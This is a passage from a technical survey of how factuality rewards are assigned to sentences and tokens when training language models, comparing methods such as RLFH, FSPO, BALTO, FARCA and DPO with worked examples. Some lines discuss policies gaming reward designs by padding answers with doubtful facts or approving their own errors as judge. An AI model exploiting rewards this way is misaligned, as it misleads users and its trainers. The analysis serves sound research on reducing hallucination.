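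An experiment by Wu and colleagues on toxic language gives some idea of how much the imperfections of real value models matter. They used Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, for both kinds of reward. The whole-response reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the complete text, and each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity it caused. The sum of the sentence rewards differs from the whole-response reward only by a constant, so both versions have the same objective, and with a perfect value model the placement of the rewards would have made no difference. The average toxicity of the most toxic of four samples was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with a single reward. Because GPU memory was limited, the value model started from a smaller version of GPT-2 than the policy did, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

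### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers knew long before language models that some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which a trainer adds rewards along the way to make learning easier. They start from an arbitrary function $\Phi$, the *potential*, which gives a number to every state. Whenever the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the trainer adds

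$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, equal to 1 here. Along any path the intermediate potentials cancel, so no detour can collect extra reward.

In the biography, the potential is the running total of sentence rewards, reset to 0 when the answer ends. It starts at 0 and then goes to 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the added rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Adding these to the final-only rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2 gives the sentence rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 1.

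Schulman and colleagues show that shaping also leaves the true advantages unchanged. It lowers the value of each state, and of every action in that state, by $\Phi$, so the difference between them, which is the advantage, stays the same. Subtracting the running totals (0, 1, 2, 1) from the perfect predictions for the final-only reward (2, 2.5, 3, 1.5) gives 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the predictions for the sentence rewards.

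Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Shaping therefore saves the same work as starting with those estimates. PPO isn't one of those algorithms, so the result is only an analogy for language models.

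*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that, without further knowledge of the task, potential differences are the only added rewards guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal. In factuality training, splitting up an existing score is therefore safe in principle, but adding a new bonus for each correct statement may change what the policy learns to write.

### Spreading one score over the tokens

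Splitting a score usually requires some judgment about the parts. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid extra labels by using numbers that the reward model already computes. To score an answer, a transformer assigns *attention weights* to the tokens, which determine how much each token contributes to the final representation. Chan and colleagues take these weights from the last layer, average them over its parallel attention heads, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the answer. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight of token $t$ and $R$ is the score, the token's reward is

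$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\,\mathbb{1}(t = T),$$

where $T$ is the last token and $\beta$ sets how much of the score the method spreads out (it has nothing to do with the KL weight). The rewards always add up to $R$. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same by writing the spread-out rewards as differences of a potential. However, their potential contains the final score and the final attention weights. An unfinished text determines these only if the rest of the answer is fixed in advance, as it is when the policy always picks its most probable token. During training, the policy samples tokens at random, and for this case they say that one can use expectations.

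More simply, the objective is the same because every answer keeps its original total reward. But individual tokens may still get the wrong credit. A late word can change the score of the whole answer, including the shares assigned to earlier tokens, yet PPO credits that word only with rewards from its own position onward.

A more basic problem for factual errors is that attention weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign as the score. Suppose the Curie biography scores 0.75 and the reward model puts 70% of its attention on the false chemistry sentence. With $\beta = 1$, that sentence receives 0.525, the largest reward in the answer. The attention may correctly identify the sentence that affected the score most, but it doesn't show whether that sentence raised or lowered the score. Only the value model could correct this, by predicting an even larger reward at that point.

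*SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy and replaces them with Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is added to the segments already present, over all possible orders of adding them. It can be negative. If the score is the number of true sentences minus the number of false ones, the Shapley values of the biography are +1, +1, −1 and +1, the same as the verdicts. With a learned reward model, the calculation depends on scores for incomplete texts. Such scores were too unreliable to help in one of the policies that Qiu and colleagues trained.

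### Adding up verdicts or averaging them

In the biography, a share of 0.75 and a sum of 2 are interchangeable because both measures rank four-sentence answers the same way. They become different objectives when the policy can choose how much to write.

Suppose a true sentence earns $a$ and a false one costs $b$. Another sentence with probability $p$ of being true changes the expected sum by $pa - (1-p)b$, so it pays to write it whenever

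$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With +1 and −1 the break-even probability is 50%. With +1 and −3 it is 75%.

When the reward is an average over sentences, the threshold depends on the rest of the answer. If $S$ of an answer's $n$ sentences are true, adding a sentence that is true with probability $p$ changes the expected share of true sentences from $S/n$ to $(S+p)/(n+1)$, which is an increase only if $p$ is greater than $S/n$. A sentence that is 90% likely to be true therefore lowers the expected reward of an answer whose sentences are all true so far.

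The table shows the expected reward for a policy that could write four sentences with a 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% chance of being true, starting with the safest:

| Sentences written | Share true | Sum, +1 and −1 | Sum, +1 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.95** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.3 | **1.6** |
| 4 | 0.81 | **2.5** | 1.0 |

The expected share of true sentences is highest when the answer has only one sentence. If each sentence is scored separately, with equal reward and penalty, writing all four sentences gives the highest expected total, even though the fourth has a 40% chance of being false. If the penalty is three times the reward, stopping after the third sentence is best. Replacing a share with sentence rewards can therefore make training lengthen answers instead of shortening them, whether or not it improves credit assignment.

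The break-even formula also applies to the question-answering rewards of Wu and colleagues. A relevant sentence with no commas or semicolons receives 0.8 if true and −0.2 if false, so writing it raises the expected reward if it has more than a 20% chance of being true. If a comma divides the sentence into two relevant pieces, it receives the relevance reward twice, and its total is positive even if it is false (−0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1). A true sentence still receives a full point more than a false one, so these rewards favor true sentences but do little to discourage doubtful ones. This leaves out the completeness reward and the KL penalty, which also affect length.

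The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* changes the threshold by subtracting the group's average reward during normalization. Adding a sentence then raises the expected total reward only if its probability of being true is above the group's average, which is 75% in the Curie example. The threshold rises as the policy becomes more accurate.

*BALTO* assigns advantages directly to tokens, so it has no sum of rewards, but Li and colleagues expected that giving every supported token a fixed positive advantage would similarly encourage factual padding. When they tried it, answers on two of their three test sets preserved more information than with *BALTO*'s usual advantages, but more of those answers contained hallucinations.

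A trainer can keep the share of true sentences as the objective and still give a reward after each sentence. The potential is then the share of true sentences so far, and each sentence's reward is the change in that share. Over the biography, the share goes from 0 to 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, so the four sentences receive 1, 0, −0.33 and 0.08. These rewards add up to 0.75, the share for the whole biography. On their own they look odd, since the true physics sentence receives 0, and a value model is needed to turn them into sensible advantages.

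### Early errors that cause later ones

Rewarding each sentence only for its own accuracy ignores its effect on later sentences, and a false statement can lead to others. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When asked separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. In those cases, the models had the knowledge to reject the false explanation but produced it because they had already committed to the answer.

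The formula for advantages has a place for such effects. Schulman and colleagues define a response function,

$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t],$$

which is how much the choice of $a_t$ changes the expected reward $l$ steps later. The true advantage is the sum of $\chi$ over all $l$. Strictly local credit keeps only the term for $l = 0$.

How much this leaves out depends on how much one error raises the chance of another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in ordinary long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and in the 8-billion-parameter model the ratio was 1.71. The larger model's next claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim, which implies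 about 50% after an unsupported one.

If these figures are causal and each claim is affected only by the one before it, then with rewards of +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, a false claim directly lowers the reward by 2 points. For the larger model, it also lowers the expected reward of the next claim by 0.41, of the one after that by 0.08, and of all later claims by about 0.52 in total. Local credit would then capture most of the combined loss, about 80% for the larger model and 94% for the smallest.

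The real effect may be smaller. Neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure detail, so a model that doesn't know it can get both wrong without one error causing the other. Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which reduces the influence of hard topics but not of hard passages within an answer. He also used a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities between one unsupported claim and the next, which prevented 21–60% of the second errors. This shows that the second error can be avoided, but not that the first caused it, because the first error stayed in the text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists two other reasons why precision might fall as an answer goes on: the model has more text to keep track of, and it may have already stated the facts it is surest of.

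In the cases that Zhang and colleagues constructed, the spread is much stronger. Take an answer with a false opening and three false sentences defending it. If the value model only counts sentences, the advantages are:

| | Opening | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only ($\lambda = 0$) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| All later rewards ($\lambda = 1$) | −6 | −4.5 | −3 | −1.5 |

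Crediting later rewards puts most of the blame on the opening, where the problem began, but it also adds noise. The same setting gave the true physics sentence an advantage of −0.5 merely because the chemistry error came next, and only many more rollouts can show whether the physics sentence contributed to that error. Schulman and colleagues describe a trade-off in which $\lambda = 1$ is correct on average however poor the value model is, but has high variance, while lower settings reduce the variance and introduce bias if the value model is wrong. A whole-response reward also reflects the harm a sentence does later in the answer, but it adds noise from everything before that sentence.

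A better value model can account for the damage before it occurs. If a false opening always led to three false sentences defending it, a perfect value model would predict −3 as soon as the opening was complete. Even with $\lambda = 0$, the opening would get an advantage of −6, and the three later sentences would each get 0 because they were no worse than expected. If the policy sometimes corrected itself after a false opening, the prediction would be higher than −3, and defending the error would also get a negative advantage.

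## From a verdict on a claim to a reward on its tokens

Verifiers usually judge rewritten claims rather than the policy's own words. The Curie biography says, "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921." To check the second half, which has no subject of its own, a fact-checking pipeline turns it into something like "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921". The verdict then applies to a sentence that isn't in the biography, but the update needs the positions of tokens the policy wrote.

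Anyone using claim-level rewards has to trace each claim back to its place in the answer and choose a reward value for every token there. They also have to decide how to treat tokens that no claim covers and how much to trust a verifier that sometimes makes mistakes.

### A reward where the claim ends

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, developed an early method of this kind, called RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination). The policy acts as its own verifier. It answers a question, splits the answer into sentences and lists the factual statements in each one. A retrieval system finds Wikipedia passages for every statement, and the policy reads them and chooses a label. Wen and colleagues set the value of each label by hand, separately for the two models they trained:

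| Policy | Wrong | Hedged wrong | Vague | Hedged correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A statement is "vague" if the passages don't show whether it is true. For Llama, the reward penalizes a vague statement almost as much as a wrong one. Song and colleagues found that most unsupported claims were unresolved rather than contradicted, so part of this penalty probably falls on true statements that the passages omit.

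The policy also grades how much each statement helps to answer the question, from 1 (useless) to 5 (answers it). The truth reward is

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\, |g(k_{\text{info}})|,$$

where $f$ is the value from the table, $g$ converts the grade into a number, and $\alpha$ is 1. For Qwen, $g$ is 1.25 for grade 5, 1 for grade 4, 0.75 for grade 3, 0.1 for grade 2 and −0.2 for grade 1. A wrong statement that answers the question therefore costs about 2.13, and a wrong supplementary detail (grade 2) costs 0.17. Wen and colleagues use these weights because a serious error can lead the model into further errors. The drawback is that Qwen has little reason to stop inventing minor details.

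RLFH decides where to place the reward by finding the *longest common subsequence* of the statement and its sentence, which is the longest series of pieces that appear in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. A second search finds the sentence in the full answer, and RLFH puts the reward on the token where the match ends. For example, the statement "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" matches "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" in its sentence. A separate statement that she won the chemistry prize matches the same words up to "Chemistry". If both statements have grade 4, Qwen gets +0.45 at "Chemistry" and −1.7 at "1921".

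The credit is less local than the reward, because PPO computes each token's advantage partly from the rewards on later tokens. Wen and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$ per token. If the wrong year, "1921", comes ten tokens after "1903", its penalty counts toward the advantage of "1903" with a weight of 60%. The value model has to cancel that effect by predicting the error.

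A policy that only wanted to avoid penalties could refuse to answer or say very little. Each sentence therefore earns a second reward,

$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\Big(\mu + \max\big(\epsilon, \textstyle\sum_i g(k^i_{\text{info}})\big)\Big),$$

with $\beta = 1.2$, $\mu = 1$ and $\epsilon = -0.9$. The logarithm makes each additional statement in a sentence worth less than the one before. This reward ignores truth, so a false statement counts as much as a true one with the same grade. Suppose all four statements in the sentence about Curie's prizes have grade 4. The truth rewards add up to −0.35 (three at 0.45 and one at −1.7), while the informativeness reward is 1.93, taking the logarithm as natural. The sentence earns 1.58 in total despite the error. Without the wrong year it would earn 3.01, so the policy still has good reason to fix or drop the date.

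The label values could also train the policy to express doubt. Hedging lowers the reward for a correct statement by 0.1 and raises it for a wrong one by 0.2 (before weighting by importance), so it increases the expected reward whenever the statement is less than two-thirds likely to be true. However, the verification prompt printed in the paper offers only "Correct", "Vague" and "Wrong", so it is unclear how often, if ever, the two hedged labels were used in training.

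### Flipping the sign of an answer's advantage

FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization) uses GRPO, which has no value model to turn local rewards into local credit, so FSPO edits the advantages directly. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, designed it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer. Such models often train on a reward for the final answer alone. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, did not, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

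FSPO treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step and compares it with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. The verifier is HHEM-2.1, a model that scores how well a text agrees with its source. A sentence $z_j$ receives $R(z_j) = 1$ if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Aha". The reward for the complete output $y$ is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(z_j),$$

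where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO converts this into one advantage $A$ for the output. Li and Ng then keep or reverse its sign in each sentence, depending on the verdict. Their rule has several cases, but they reduce to

$$\hat A_j = \begin{cases} R(z_j)\,|A| & \text{if } R(z_j) \neq 0,\\ A & \text{if } R(z_j) = 0. \end{cases}$$

The four-sentence version of the Curie biography shows the effect. Suppose it is the reasoning in a group of four outputs whose final answers are all correct:

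| Share of true sentences in the other three | Advantage under ordinary GRPO | FSPO, true sentences | FSPO, false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | +1.41 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The update never lowers the probability of a true sentence or raises that of a false one. But its size depends on how the whole output compares with the rest of its group. If the output is far below average, its few true sentences get an unusually large boost. If it is exactly average, $A$ is zero and its false sentence gets no correction, although Li and Ng argue that a supported or contradicted sentence always receives a non-zero advantage. Adding the sentence scores to the reward makes exact ties less common than with a simple 0 or 1 for the final answer.

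FSPO also judges each sentence as a unit. In the original biography, both prizes are in one sentence, so "1903" would get the same negative advantage as "1921". Because most sentences in a good answer are true, positive credit outweighs negative credit. In the first row of the table, three sentences move up by 1.73 each and one moves down by the same amount.

### Matching every penalty with positive credit

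BALTO, developed by Li and colleagues, addresses both problems by penalizing only the wrong words and limiting the positive credit. In a single call, its evaluator, the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the claims, compares them with the supplied documents and copies out the smallest piece of text responsible for each error. If only the percentage is wrong in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", the evaluator copies out "11.4%".

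Because the evaluator has to copy this piece exactly from the answer, ordinary text search can usually find it. If an exact search fails, the software tries again ignoring Markdown formatting, then ignoring spaces, and then ignoring formatting, spaces and punctuation together. It then converts character positions into token positions. A year like "1921" can be one token or several, and splitting the text again may not reproduce the tokens that the policy sampled. When it doesn't, the software decodes the original tokens from the start and records where each one ends. When the evaluator can't isolate the wrong part of a claim, BALTO marks the whole claim.

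With $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens from supported claims, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it is wrong},\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

Correct words in a false claim fall under "otherwise" unless they are also part of a supported claim. A token that is wrong in one claim counts as wrong even if it is also part of a supported claim.

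In an answer with 2 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, BALTO gives each wrong token −1 and each supported token 2/40, or 0.05. The penalties add up to −2 and the positive credit to +2. BALTO then divides the update by the number of wrong and supported tokens, here 42. With 10 wrong tokens and the same 40 supported ones, each supported token would get 0.25, and the totals would be −10 and +10, divided by 50. The update becomes stronger as the share of factual text that is wrong rises.

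An error-free answer gets no positive credit because $N^-$ is zero. Li and colleagues chose this so that the policy would not learn to add safe but redundant facts. If an answer has errors but no supported claims, only the penalties remain. Their claim that the advantages always stay between −1 and 1 assumes that supported tokens outnumber wrong ones. With 30 wrong tokens and 10 supported ones, each supported token would get +3. This could matter for error-filled biographies like those ChatGPT wrote in 2023.

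### How much positive credit is enough

The balance matters because lowering the probability of a wrong word raises the probability of every alternative, including other wrong words. Penalizing "1921", for example, makes 1922 more likely. A penalty on "in", just before the year, also makes the sentence more likely to end without a date. Positive credit on supported claims encourages the policy to keep stating facts.

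Li and colleagues tested different amounts of credit with Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, the financial question set from their pilot study. They measured faithfulness as the share of answers with no hallucinated claim. They counted an answer as informative if it had at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The Q-Score is faithfulness multiplied by informativeness. The second column below shows the total positive credit the 40 supported tokens in the example would receive, against a penalty of −2.

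| Credit per supported token | Total in the example | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| Half the balanced amount | 1 | 87.5% | 43.4% | 38.0 |
| Balanced | 2 | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| Twice the balanced amount | 4 | 90.2% | 54.1% | 48.8 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 12 | 40.6% | 62.4% | 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1 | 40 | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |

The balanced amount gives the best faithfulness and Q-Score. Without positive credit, almost two-thirds of answers contain fewer claims than before training, and faithfulness drops by 14 points. With a fixed credit of 1, more than three-quarters of answers contain at least as many claims as before training, but half of all answers contain a hallucination, presumably because 40 units of positive credit outweigh 2 units of penalty.

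The Q-Score needs careful interpretation. The untrained model's informativeness is 100% by definition, so its Q-Score of 34.6 is just its faithfulness. Training with no positive credit, or with a fixed credit of 0.3, therefore lowers the Q-Score even though both make answers more faithful. The claim count also includes false claims, and an answer with one claim fewer than the original scores the same as an empty answer.

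The share of answers that are both faithful and informative depends on how the two groups overlap, so multiplying the two percentages doesn't give it. The percentages do set limits, however. With balanced credit, at least 50.4% of answers must be both, since the two percentages add up to 150.4. At most 49.6% can be both with a fixed credit of 1, and at most 36.1% with no credit. Balanced credit therefore does better than those two settings on this test set, whatever the overlap. The limits don't show whether it also does better than doubling the credit.

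Oddly, a fixed credit of 0.3 produced less faithful answers than a fixed credit of 1. The same happened on RAGTruth, a collection of document-based tasks, but not on ConFiQA's counterfactual questions. The results include only one figure per setting, so ordinary variation between training runs might explain some of this.

Li and colleagues describe the fixed settings as a test of RLFH's reward design, but their version only loosely resembles it. Every token of a supported claim gets positive credit, so a ten-token claim with a credit of 1 per token gets 10 units, while a two-token error gets −2. RLFH gives one reward per statement, and it penalizes a wrong statement nearly four times as much as it rewards a correct one with Qwen, and 11 times as much with Llama. It also uses a value model. The poor results for fixed credit show what happens when positive credit outweighs the penalties, a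 problem that RLFH's reward values mostly avoid.

Li and colleagues also tried penalizing each whole false claim instead of just the wrong words. The Q-Score fell to 38.6, with faithfulness at 82.4% and informativeness at 46.8%. This supports penalizing only the wrong words, but marking whole claims may also have made the whole update stronger. If the two wrong tokens in the example belong to a ten-token claim, marking the whole claim raises $N^-$ from 2 to 10, and the balancing rule then raises the credit for each supported token from 0.05 to 0.25.

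### When the verdict is wrong

Placing rewards precisely is only useful if the verdicts are mostly right. Li and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by corrupting BALTO's labels on FinLLM-Eval. Removing the penalty from a random 20% of hallucinated tokens reduced the Q-Score from 53.6 to 48.7 and faithfulness to 87.5%. Relabelling a random 20% of supported tokens as hallucinated reduced the Q-Score to 33.2, slightly below the untrained model's score, and faithfulness to 76.5%.

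They conclude that false alarms do more damage than missed errors. That may be true, but when most tokens are supported, the same error percentage produces more false alarms than missed errors. In an answer with 2 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, missing 20% of the wrong tokens removes 0.4 penalties on average. Mislabelling 20% of the supported tokens as wrong adds 8 false penalties, so 8 of the 10 penalized tokens would be supported. A fair comparison would need the same number of mistakes of each kind.

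In a human check, 81.3% of the claims the evaluator flagged were real hallucinations, so in practice it raises far fewer false alarms than the corrupted labels did.

The rate of missed errors may be closer to the level in the test. The evaluator extracted 88.8% of claims, recognized 92.4% of errors, and located 89.8% of the wrong tokens in correctly identified false claims. If these rates multiply, about 26% of hallucinated tokens escape a penalty. The 20% in the test comes on top of that, which makes the small drop in Q-Score more reassuring. However, the human check was small, and its averages may hide differences between the three datasets.

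Random label errors are also easier to tolerate than systematic ones. If an evaluator occasionally penalizes a correct revenue figure, other rollouts will usually offset the error, but if it rejects every figure that requires a calculation, the policy learns to avoid calculations. The tests wouldn't fully reveal this, because the same Qwen model labelled the training answers and measured faithfulness and informativeness, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both training and evaluation.

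Wen and colleagues varied the judge and kept the rest of RLFH the same. They measured the average FActScore on three sets of questions, using a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to do the scoring. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.638 before training. Training raised this to 0.643 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite as the judge, 0.666 with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.668 with either a frozen copy of Qwen or the policy itself. The same reward rules can therefore produce almost no improvement or a modest one, depending on which model supplies the labels.

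The judge also affected how much the policy wrote. Before training, Llama's biographies contained 17.7 correct facts on average. This fell to 5.7 after training with DeepSeek-V2-Lite as the judge and to 6.8 with a frozen Qwen2.5-7B, but only to 17.3 when Llama judged itself. One possible reason is that the other models rejected more of Llama's statements, which would make it safer to leave statements out under such heavy penalties. The paper doesn't report how often each judge was right, so this is a guess. Wen and colleagues also warn that a policy judging itself could approve its own errors.

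### Weighting verdicts by their evidence

A trainer can also give less weight to doubtful verdicts. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *FARCA* (Fact-Aligned Reliability-Aware Credit Assignment) by checking every claim twice, the second time without its most relevant piece of evidence. They assume that a sound verdict should change when the evidence behind it is removed.

Their method builds on FSPO but works with smaller pieces of text. In a pilot study, they examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 questions that require several facts. Its sentences often mixed true and false claims. When all the claims in a sentence or answer shared one score, "a substantial portion" of them received credit with the wrong sign.

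FARCA uses GPT-4o to extract atomic facts from each sentence and copy the words that each fact came from. One example in the prompt is the sentence "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer", which yields three facts with the source texts "Marie Curie was a famous chemist", "physicist" and "writer". A verdict that she wasn't a famous writer would affect only the word "writer".

Software corrects some common matching mistakes. If a name occurs twice in a sentence, it searches from left to right so that a later fact isn't matched to the earlier mention. It also checks that a rewritten subject such as "Marie Curie" is matched to the right "she", and it discards facts whose source text it can't find. During training, it located about 98.3% of the extracted facts. But the matched text covers the whole fact, not just the wrong part. If GPT-4o treats "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry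 in 1921" as one fact, all of those words get the verdict on the year, as in the BALTO test that penalized whole claims.

The verifier is an open version of HHEM-2.1, which gives each fact a support score $h$ between 0 and 1. FARCA rescales it to $r = 2h - 1$, so that full support is +1 and no support is −1. A sentence encoder, which measures similarity of meaning, then finds the evidence sentence closest to the fact. FARCA removes that sentence and runs the verifier again to get a second score, $\tilde r$. The difference determines the weight of the verdict:

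$$\Delta = |r - \tilde r|, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - \mu)/\tau}}.$$

Xie and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.2 and $\mu$ to 0.16, the median difference in a sample of training data. They had people check the verdicts of three verifiers. Accuracy rose steadily with $\Delta$ for all three, which supports using $\Delta$ as a sign of reliability.

The weight affects training in two places. It scales each fact's contribution to the answer's reward, which also includes points for a correct final answer and the right format. GRPO turns the total into an advantage $A$, and the weight then determines how far each fact can depart from it:

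$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

If $w$ were 1 for every fact, this would be FSPO's rule with a continuous score and smaller units. Lower weights keep each token's advantage closer to that of the whole answer. Tokens in several facts get the average, and tokens outside any fact keep $A$, whereas BALTO gives no credit to text outside its checked claims.

The weight never reaches zero. The following values illustrate this for a verifier that fully rejects the false fact ($r = -1$) and fully accepts the true one ($r = 1$).

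| Change when the evidence is removed ($\Delta$) | Weight ($w$) | False fact in an answer with $A = +1$ | True fact in an answer with $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.97 | +0.97 |

FARCA can reverse the sign of the original advantage only if the score changes by more than 0.16. This is a sensible precaution when the verifier has accepted a true fact for no good reason, but it is less suitable for fabricated facts. If the supplied documents contain nothing about a claim, there is no decisive sentence to remove, so the score should be low both times. The verdict is then correct but gets the minimum weight, and the fabricated words still become more probable in a good answer.

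A contradiction can have the same problem. Suppose one sentence in the documents states that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. The claim that she won it in 1921 gets a low score with that sentence and may get an equally low score without it, because nothing supports 1921 in either case. The true claim about 1911 would lose its support if the sentence were removed, so it would receive a high weight. The method can give full weight to the rejection of 1921 only if the verifier scores a contradicted claim clearly lower than one the documents don't mention.

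In the training records, FARCA reversed the sign of the original advantage for 10.7% of the pieces of text it matched to facts, and the score changed by more than 0.16 for 36.3% of facts. Where an individual verdict conflicted with the answer's advantage, Xie and colleagues report an average correction strength of 77.1% for contradicted facts and 75.6% for supported ones. These are almost equal, so the weakness with false facts may be smaller in practice than the formula suggests.

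To measure the benefit of the weights, Xie and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with $w$ set to 1 for every fact. Its average score on four hallucination tests fell from 25.36 to 24.43. The average was 24.40 when they kept the weights but spread the verdicts over whole sentences. Replacing the continuous scores with +1, 0 and −1 gave an average of 24.89.

These differences are small, and the results don't include repeated runs. Changing $\tau$ to 0.1 or 0.3 gives a rough idea of the variation, since the average stayed between 25.31 and 25.47. The drop without reliability weights is several times larger than that range. But the four tests mostly check whether a model can give or recognize a correct answer. They don't count the false claims in a long answer, so it is uncertain how much the weights would help against the false alarms that did the most damage in the BALTO experiment.

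## Sentence-level factuality labels in preference training

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs, each labeled to show which answer is better, much as one would train a classifier. Unlike PPO and GRPO, it doesn't need new rollouts and scores for them throughout training. For factuality, a verifier can label the pairs by checking how much of each answer is true. But DPO treats each answer as a unit, so it has the same problem as a whole-response reward in assigning credit to individual sentences.

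### How a pair of answers changes the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of maximizing reward while staying close to the reference model. For a reward $r(x,y)$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let $\ell(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. For the best policy, the reward is then

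$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is higher for answers that the policy has made more probable than they were under the reference model. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and drops out when comparing two answers to it. DPO assumes that the chance of preferring one answer is $\sigma$ of the difference in reward, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

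$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big).$$

Reducing this loss moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta w \left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right).$$

The weight $w$ is 1/2 at the start of training. It approaches 1 if the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and 0 if it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

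An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its sentences. Every sentence in the preferred answer therefore gets the same push up, and every sentence in the rejected answer gets the same push down. Take these two answers about Marie Curie:

> Preferred: She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921.
>
> Rejected: She moved to Paris in 1891. She won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1921.

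The first answer is preferred because three of its four atomic claims are true, compared with two of four in the second. DPO then makes the false chemistry sentence more probable and the true sentence about Paris less probable. Some of this noise cancels over many pairs, as it does with whole-response rewards, because true sentences appear more often in preferred answers. If both answers begin with the same sentence, its two terms cancel exactly, so the sentence has no effect on the DPO update.

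DPO can learn some token-level credit from whole-answer preferences. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that for the optimal policy, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at a single token equals the token's reward plus the change in predicted future reward. This is the $\delta$ that PPO would compute with a perfect value model. But the result describes the end point of ideal training, and the credit can shift a good deal before then. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked these implied token rewards during one training run and found only limited overlap between the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints and the top 20% at the end.

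### Leaving out the misleading sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, use sentence labels to remove the two unwanted effects. An annotator model gives sentence $s_i$ the label $a_i = 0$ if it contains no hallucination and $a_i = 1$ if it does. The loss then uses only some of the sentences on each side:

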